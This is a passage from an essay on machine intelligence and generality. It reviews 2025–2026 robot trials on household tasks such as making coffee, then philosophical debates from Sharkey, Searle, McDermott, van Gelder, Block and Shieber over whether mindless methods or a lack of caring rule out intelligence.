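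A robot can also act alone, but only on tasks it has been trained to do. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released video of robots running Gemini Robotics 2 as they screwed in a light bulb and tied up a rubbish bag. The company described them as fully autonomous, but Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* points out that DeepMind had trained the model on every task in the video. Even with that training it often failed, with success rates of 92% for unscrewing a bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 44% for tying the bag, according to DeepMind's own figures in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

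Teleoperation has a legitimate use in training. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings, as the designer of a set of household challenges for robots explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had expected spreading peanut butter and turning a key to require a sense of touch, but robots from the American company Physical Intelligence did both within months using only cameras. He says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. The robots' success rate across his challenges averaged about 52%, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI.

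### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The table lists trials in which no person steered the robot. The first two rows are the closest to a stranger's kitchen.

| System and date | Task | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, April 2025 | Put dishes in the sink, clothes in a basket and items in a drawer | Three real homes new to the robot, 10 trials per task | Consistent success, with credit for partly finished tasks |
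| Helix 2.5, September 2026 | Tidy living rooms, fold towels, make beds | 30 real homes new to the robot | 56% of trials completed in full |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Sort car parts into trays | Two Mercedes-Benz factories, after weeks of extra training | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Ten household and industrial tasks | Simulated humanoid, 100 trials in changed scenes after practice | 61% |
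| Nine language models, November 2026 | 16 whole jobs in places such as cafés and shops | Simulated two-armed robot | None completed |

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. If someone asks it to put the dishes in the sink, it first produces a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and then the arm movements to carry it out. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and from the web.

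*π0.5* (2025) varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of examples the same. The robot generally did better in unfamiliar rooms when it had trained in more places. With 104, it did about as well as a model that had trained in the test rooms, so practice in a particular kitchen no longer gave much advantage for simple tidying. Rivière and Denain note that the robot still often doesn't succeed on the first try.

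Figure, a Californian company, scored its Helix 2.5 model more strictly, counting a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots had practised these tasks elsewhere but never in the 30 test homes. The full model completed 56% of trials, while a version trained the same way but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. This is fairly direct support for the view that robots have lacked data. If each task had 20 independent steps, a 56% success rate would mean that each step worked about 97% of the time.

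Neither company tested anything as complicated as making tea. Rivière and Denain rated household tasks on a five-stage scale in February 2026 and put tidying a bedroom at the third stage, "validated in lab". They put cooking a simple meal at the first stage because robots had demonstrated only parts of it, often with ingredients people had already cut up. Kitchens vary enormously, and cooking has steps that must happen on time, so an error can be impossible to undo. Making tea is simpler than their cooking task, which also required learning new recipes from a few demonstrations, but it shares both difficulties.

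The number of trials also matters. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that 90% success in 70 trials is compatible with a true success rate between 80.5% and 95.9%. By the same method, nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between about 56% and nearly 100%.

### Robots that make coffee

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a robot making tea in a stranger's kitchen, but several groups have tested robots on making coffee. The University of Edinburgh announced one such study, led by Ruaridh Mon-Williams, in *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (March 2025). The robot is a single arm with seven joints. After a spoken request, it searches the kitchen for a mug, measures out the coffee and pours water from a kettle. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world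 challenges* reports that it works out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. These abilities cover much of what making tea requires, including dealing with unfamiliar cupboards.

Other coffee robots start with everything they need in view. TechSpot watched Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, fill and tamp the coffee for an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) learned from its own attempts to make double espressos on a commercial machine. Using one espresso machine is a narrow skill, much like playing chess.

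The company's next model was broader. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that it operates an espresso machine as well as the specialised models do, with no extra training for that task. Their recordings included clumsy and failed attempts, which a robot would normally learn to copy, so they labelled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At test time they ask for a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. A second model also draws a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, which helps when an instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out details like how to hold the handle.

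π0.7 can follow instructions in kitchens it has not seen, and a person can talk it through a new appliance. In one example, the coach guided it step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers can then train the part that produces the smaller instructions on a record of the coaching, so that the robot does the job alone. This is fairly close to what a guest does after asking how the kettle works. But the coach supplies the plan the first time, so a coached run would not pass the stricter tea test.

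### Accuracy at one job, and language models in control

The highest success rate in the table comes from the most familiar setting. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how Apollo 2 humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took loose parts from bins at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. The robots corrected their own slips without help, as a long job requires. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. A robot that makes tea anywhere needs both, because scalding someone one time in 25 would be unacceptable.

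General-purpose language models can take on a wide range of tasks, but they cannot yet handle objects reliably through a robot. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on controlling a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. Each model wrote code to move the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task, in which they could save notes, and were then tested in scenes with different layouts and lighting. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, also mastered a toy piano and an abacus. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in the rack across 90 dishwasher trials. Seven of the nine broke a dish that they had been told was fragile.

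Specialised robot models have the opposite weakness. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly had the top score. Astra did very well on tasks that require some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best specialised models handled precise movements better but coped badly when the meaning of the task varied. Astra came first only because enough of the tasks tested knowledge, so a slightly different selection of tasks could have put another model on top.

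These scores also depend heavily on how the model connects to the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles movement. In a separate experiment by a group called Robocurve, Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After the group added tools for adjusting its speed and sending several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median of 4 minutes, so at least some of its earlier failures came from the controls.

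## Whether mindless methods or a lack of caring rule out intelligence

Some critics would deny that a robot was intelligent even if it could make tea in any kitchen and win at Go, because it only calculates or because it doesn't care how the tea turns out. Doing more kinds of task would not answer either objection, so both are separate from the question of generality. Sharkey said in 2016 that AlphaGo does not care whether it wins. He had gone further in 2009, in a *New Scientist* interview headed "Why AI is a dangerous dream".

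### Sharkey's 2009 interview

*New Scientist* asked Sharkey whether machines are capable of intelligence. He answered that so far they are not, at least in the sense that animals are, in a passage reprinted in World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* (2009). He admired AI as engineering that helps people model living systems, but said the intelligent one is the person who designs and programs the machine. He added that machines have no will or desire, so he saw no reason they would want to take over the world.

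Sharkey also thought that AI relies on illusion. Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that robotics exploits our tendency to see machines as animals. He compared roboticists to makers of automata going back to Hero of Alexandria in the first century, who used tricks to make their machines seem alive. His modern examples were robots that move silicone faces to show empathy and programs that search a database for a suitable sentence. He feared that people who believed in the illusion would hand over wars, policing and the care of vulnerable people to machines without compassion or understanding. Making Science Public's *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic* (2026) applies this idea, which he developed with Amanda Sharkey, to today's chatbots.

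This is a good warning about friendly faces and fluent conversation, because a machine can display sympathy without having any. Even Kasparov wrote, in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, that he got his first glimpse of artificial intelligence when Deep Blue offered him a pawn in 1996. But the warning applies less well to game results. Deep Blue could not have won the 1997 match by only seeming to play well, so if people were under an illusion, it was about the machine's other abilities.

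Sharkey's most ambitious suggestion was that the mind could be a physical system that no computer can recreate. He did not claim to know this, and said intelligence might equally be computational. Advancing Technologies' *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2009) replied that the suggestion needed evidence, and that Sharkey was judging all of AI by existing examples such as Deep Blue. Another reader compared his reasoning to arguments from 1903 that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. One defender pointed out that philosophers have no agreed way to determine which computation a physical system carries out, so nobody could be certain that a program had recreated a particular mind.

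Sharkey's suggestion that the brain may do something no computer can copy is hard to rule out, but it does little to support his case. A computer might still get the same results in a different way, as Deep Blue did at chess. The complaint about relying on Deep Blue is also stronger now, because AlphaGo Zero later found strategies in Go that nobody had taught it.

### Whether Watson knew that it had won

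After Watson's victory in 2011, John Searle wrote an article for *The Wall Street Journal* headed "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". Warthen, in *Just FYI*, quotes its main argument, a short version of Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols, although he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and an English rule book tells him which symbols to pass back. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer has nothing that he lacks in the room, so he concludes that Watson understood nothing either.

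Ferrucci, Watson's chief designer, gave a different sceptic an answer to this. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that he asked Ferrucci whether Watson knew it had won. Ferrucci said yes, "Because I told it that it won."

The joke works because "know" can mean several things. If someone added the result to Watson's library, Watson could answer a clue about it, and most people know who won in much the same way. Shermer meant feeling a flush of pride, and he pointed out that programming Watson to scream in victory would not make it feel any. Searle would object that the added result is just another string of symbols that means nothing to Watson.

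The usual reply to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man inside does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist Hector Levesque challenges this answer in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* with a simpler case. A person who cannot add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and uses a book to produce their sums. A book that listed every possible sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Any book that could exist would have to give a method for adding, and someone who had memorised the method and used it correctly would know how to add.

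So Searle can't assume that memorising a rule book would teach him nothing. Levesque's example doesn't settle the question for Chinese, because knowing a language seems to take more than producing the right symbols. A speaker also connects the word for "kettle" with actual kettles. But even if Searle is right, his argument applies to every digital computer, so it has no bearing on how narrow Watson was.

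### Intelligence built from unintelligent steps

The complaint that a machine only calculates was common after Deep Blue's win. An essay in the Washington Examiner, for example, works out that the machine weighed 36 billion outcomes in the three minutes allowed for an average move, and insists that computers do not think. McDermott's reply, that intelligence has to come from unintelligent steps, is hard to avoid. An account of how people play chess that included the step "spot the good move" would leave out what we wanted to understand.

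When people told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew. They usually said that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. McDermott agreed that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue does. If most of their skill instead comes from comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied, we call it insight because the right position just occurs to them. We would call a computer blind for doing the same thing, because we could watch it check all 10,000.

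He made the same point about speech recognition, which then relied on a statistical theory called hidden Markov models. People have no idea how they recognise words, so their brains might be using something very like this theory, even if they have never heard of it and the words simply sound familiar.

McDermott's argument shows that mindless steps don't rule out intelligence, but it can't show that Deep Blue is intelligent, since a pocket calculator's steps are just as mindless.

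McDermott concluded that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to reach the opposite conclusion. The Spokesman-Review quotes him as saying that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". McDermott likens thinking to flying, which we recognise by the result, while Hofstadter likens it to flapping, which is only one way of getting that result. The comparison can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about whether "thinking" refers to an achievement or a process.

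### A tool that does not care

In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, a 1997 AAAI workshop paper, Ford and Hayes class Deep Blue as a tool, like a scientific calculator, because it has no agenda of its own and only finds good moves. They deny that this makes it unintelligent. If playing chess takes intellectual ability, they argue, then a program that plays it successfully is intelligent. They imagine a dog that is the second-best chess player in the world. Everyone would agree, they say, that the dog was very smart, even if it couldn't hold a conversation or fully understand what a chess match is.

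The example of the dog is persuasive partly because we would expect the dog to be clever in other ways too, which we can't expect of a machine built only to play chess. Still, the example shows that we can call something intelligent without first asking whether it understands what it has achieved.

The philosopher Alva Noë, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *More on Watson*, grants that Watson may be a useful tool but says that it "isn't smart", because it understands what it is doing no better than an ant understands public health. Noë could agree with Ford and Hayes on every fact about a machine and still disagree with them about whether to call it smart.

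Ford and Hayes go further and count emotional reactions among the weaknesses of human players, along with limited short-term memory and a tendency to get distracted. They think a tool is valuable because it is unlike us, and that complaining about this is like criticising a cheese grater for making poor omelettes. They cite HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, as a warning. In their reading, HAL broke down because its designers gave it human-like emotions and then required it to lie to its friends.

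"Caring" can mean having feelings about a result, or having an aim and acting on it. Feelings seem to make little difference to how well someone does a single task. A surgeon bored by routine operations may still perform them superbly, and we wouldn't think her less intelligent for it. An aim matters more, and Deep Blue had one in a limited sense, since it always chose the move that its search rated best. A general machine might need richer aims to decide for itself what to learn next, and Jean-Christophe Baillie included some motive to act among his requirements for such a machine. But people can also supply the aims, as they do when they ask a language model for help.

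A machine can have an aim in the thin sense, and achieve it, without desiring anything, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov. Machines' lack of desire is therefore less reassuring than Sharkey took it to be.

### Formal intelligence and common sense

In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) rejected both popular reactions to Deep Blue's chess match. Alarmists saw Deep Blue as the first of an army of superhuman intellects. Deflationists saw it as an overgrown cash register, arguing that it only calculates and that it can do nothing except play chess.

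Van Gelder traces this second argument to René Descartes, who in 1637 proposed two ways to tell a person from a machine built to imitate one. You could try to hold a conversation with it, or see how wide a range of things it can do. To illustrate the second test, van Gelder says that some machines shear sheep better than people can, but nobody should expect them to knit a jumper "or even make a cup of tea". Van Gelder used the tea example 19 years before Sharkey applied it to AlphaGo.

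Deep Blue fails both of Descartes's tests, but van Gelder still credits it with a significant measure of formal intelligence, though only in chess. Formal intelligence works in systems like chess, where the rules define every move and nothing outside the board is relevant. He distinguishes it from common sense, which works where nobody can list the options or say in advance what might matter. Even the right reply to "How are you doing?" depends on who is asking, where, and in what tone of voice. He adds that neither kind of intelligence easily turns into the other. Deep Blue can't do the weekly shopping, and most people have common sense but are inept at formal logic.

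This is close to McDermott's "little bit" of intelligence, and it fits the facts about Deep Blue better than either extreme. Van Gelder also says that the secret of good chess is ignoring the overwhelming majority of possible lines. This supporting claim is weaker, because it describes AlphaGo's search better than Deep Blue's. He was also wrong to think that common sense might take centuries, and that machines would hold conversations only after scientists had worked out what an ordinary person knows and how that knowledge is organised. Language models learned to converse from huge amounts of text before anyone had worked this out.

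### Block's giant table

McDermott and van Gelder think that a machine can be intelligent even if its methods look mindless. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a method so mindless that a machine using it would not be intelligent even if it behaved perfectly. Block was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

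Block starts from the set of all conversations that people could type in an hour, which is enormous but finite because the vocabulary and the time are both limited. Programmers pick out every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible throughout, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store them all in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

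This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

He supports this verdict with a trick from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so in effect they are playing each other. Jones looks like a genius until we find out how he does it.

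Block's conclusion doesn't help people who say machines only do what their programmers tell them. He expects an intelligent machine to have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and says its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own even if we owe it to our parents. He also allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. The table fails because it only echoes thinking that other people have done. By this standard, Deep Blue echoed grandmasters when it played from its opening book, but its search later found moves that nobody had chosen in advance.

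### Why the table could not exist

Block knew that the table would be too large to build. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block is right in principle. But someone judging a real machine can ignore tables that could never exist, so Shieber asks how long a conversation the largest possible table could sustain.

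A table of all possible conversations can cover only short ones, because each extra bit of information doubles the number of possible conversations. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, starts from an estimate that the universe can hold 10¹²⁰ bits, and raises it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. A table with 10²⁰⁰ entries can cover only log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits of conversation. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the table covers about 133 words, or 40 seconds of conversation at 200 words a minute.

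In the later paper *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also allowed for the time a signal needs to reach the far parts of the store, which cut the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

A machine could also pass a test by luck. Shieber deals with this by repeating the test on conversations drawn at random from all possible ones. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would reply sensibly in at least three-quarters of 1,000 random ones is about 1 in 10²⁷. Passing many varied tests is therefore very strong evidence that a machine has a general ability to converse and isn't reciting stored replies.

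Real judges don't draw their questions at random from everything anyone could say, so they may miss a weakness that rarely comes up. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, for example, went unnoticed through a great many ordinary games. Shieber also accepts that a machine could cheat by relaying the questions to someone else, which is Jones's trick. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument, so another argument might still show that a machine can pass the Turing test without being intelligent.

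### Why breadth makes the difference

Shieber's reply is stronger for broad systems than for narrow ones because a narrow task may have few enough situations to store in a table. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a small table can play it perfectly. Draughts is much harder, but *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (Hayes, 2012) describes how Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Their database gave the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, almost 40 trillion positions. At two bits each, they take up about 10 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Flawless play at the end of a game of draughts is therefore not evidence that a system is doing more than looking up answers in a table, though an hour of sensible conversation with no limits on topic would be excellent evidence of that.

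Go is narrow too, but it has far too many positions for a complete table, so AlphaGo was not playing from one. But a table isn't the only mindless method. Levesque (2014) notes in *On Our Best Behaviour* that tricks that seem to have little to do with intelligence can produce a good imitation of intelligent behaviour. For a narrow task, designers can also supply a method that works only for that task, such as Deep Blue's formula for judging chess positions. A system that does well at thousands of unrelated tasks must have either thousands of separate methods or some abilities that it can use in many of the tasks. The more tasks it can do, especially new ones, the less plausible it is that it has a separate method for each.

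Language models have trained on so much text that they may have seen the answers to a well-known exam. But they can't have stored a reply to every possible conversation, so success with new questions is better evidence of intelligence than a high score on old ones.

### The AI effect

Defenders of AI often complain that critics redefine intelligence each time a machine succeeds, a pattern known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. A well-known quip defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Sharkey makes the same complaint about the critics who moved from chess to Go.

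Hofstadter looks like a clear example. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his 1979 prediction that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't.

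But Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess, not about general intelligence. He had treated chess as a proxy for general intelligence, which is harder to test. Suppose he had thought that a general program had a 90% chance of beating the world champion and a narrow one only a 1% chance. If he first gave a program a 10% chance of being general, a win would raise this to about 91%. Once he learned that narrow programs can win just as often as general ones, a win would leave it at 10%. He means the same thing by "general" throughout, so it is fair for him to look for a better test.

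Many AI researchers had also valued chess for what it might reveal. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov writes that they were pleased by Deep Blue's win but dismayed, because their predecessors had dreamed of a machine that played with human creativity and intuition. According to Hayes, Arthur Samuel also wanted his draughts program to teach him something about learning.

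A change of test is unfair when the critic's only reason is that a machine has passed the old one, or that we now understand how it did so. McDermott's argument shows why understanding the method is not enough. A fair critic can say what the old test was meant to measure and give separate evidence that the machine lacks it. This is easy to do for breadth in AlphaGo's case, because the program can't even play chess. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had a harder case to make. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* summarises his 1998 article "Chess Is Too Easy", in which he argued that computers will never be the intellectual equals of people, however often they beat grandmasters. Deep Blue's limits are good evidence that chess was a poor test, but they can't support the claim that no future machine will match people.

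Hofstadter's later change of mind shows the risk of judging a machine by its method alone. In remarks quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he says he would never have thought deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, as they do in language models. A commenter replied that these models feed each word they produce back in as input, so they form a kind of loop when in use.

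Winning at chess or Go was never a test of caring, so critics who object that a winning machine doesn't care haven't changed the standard. For the same reason, neither winning a game nor making a perfect cup of tea could answer their objection.
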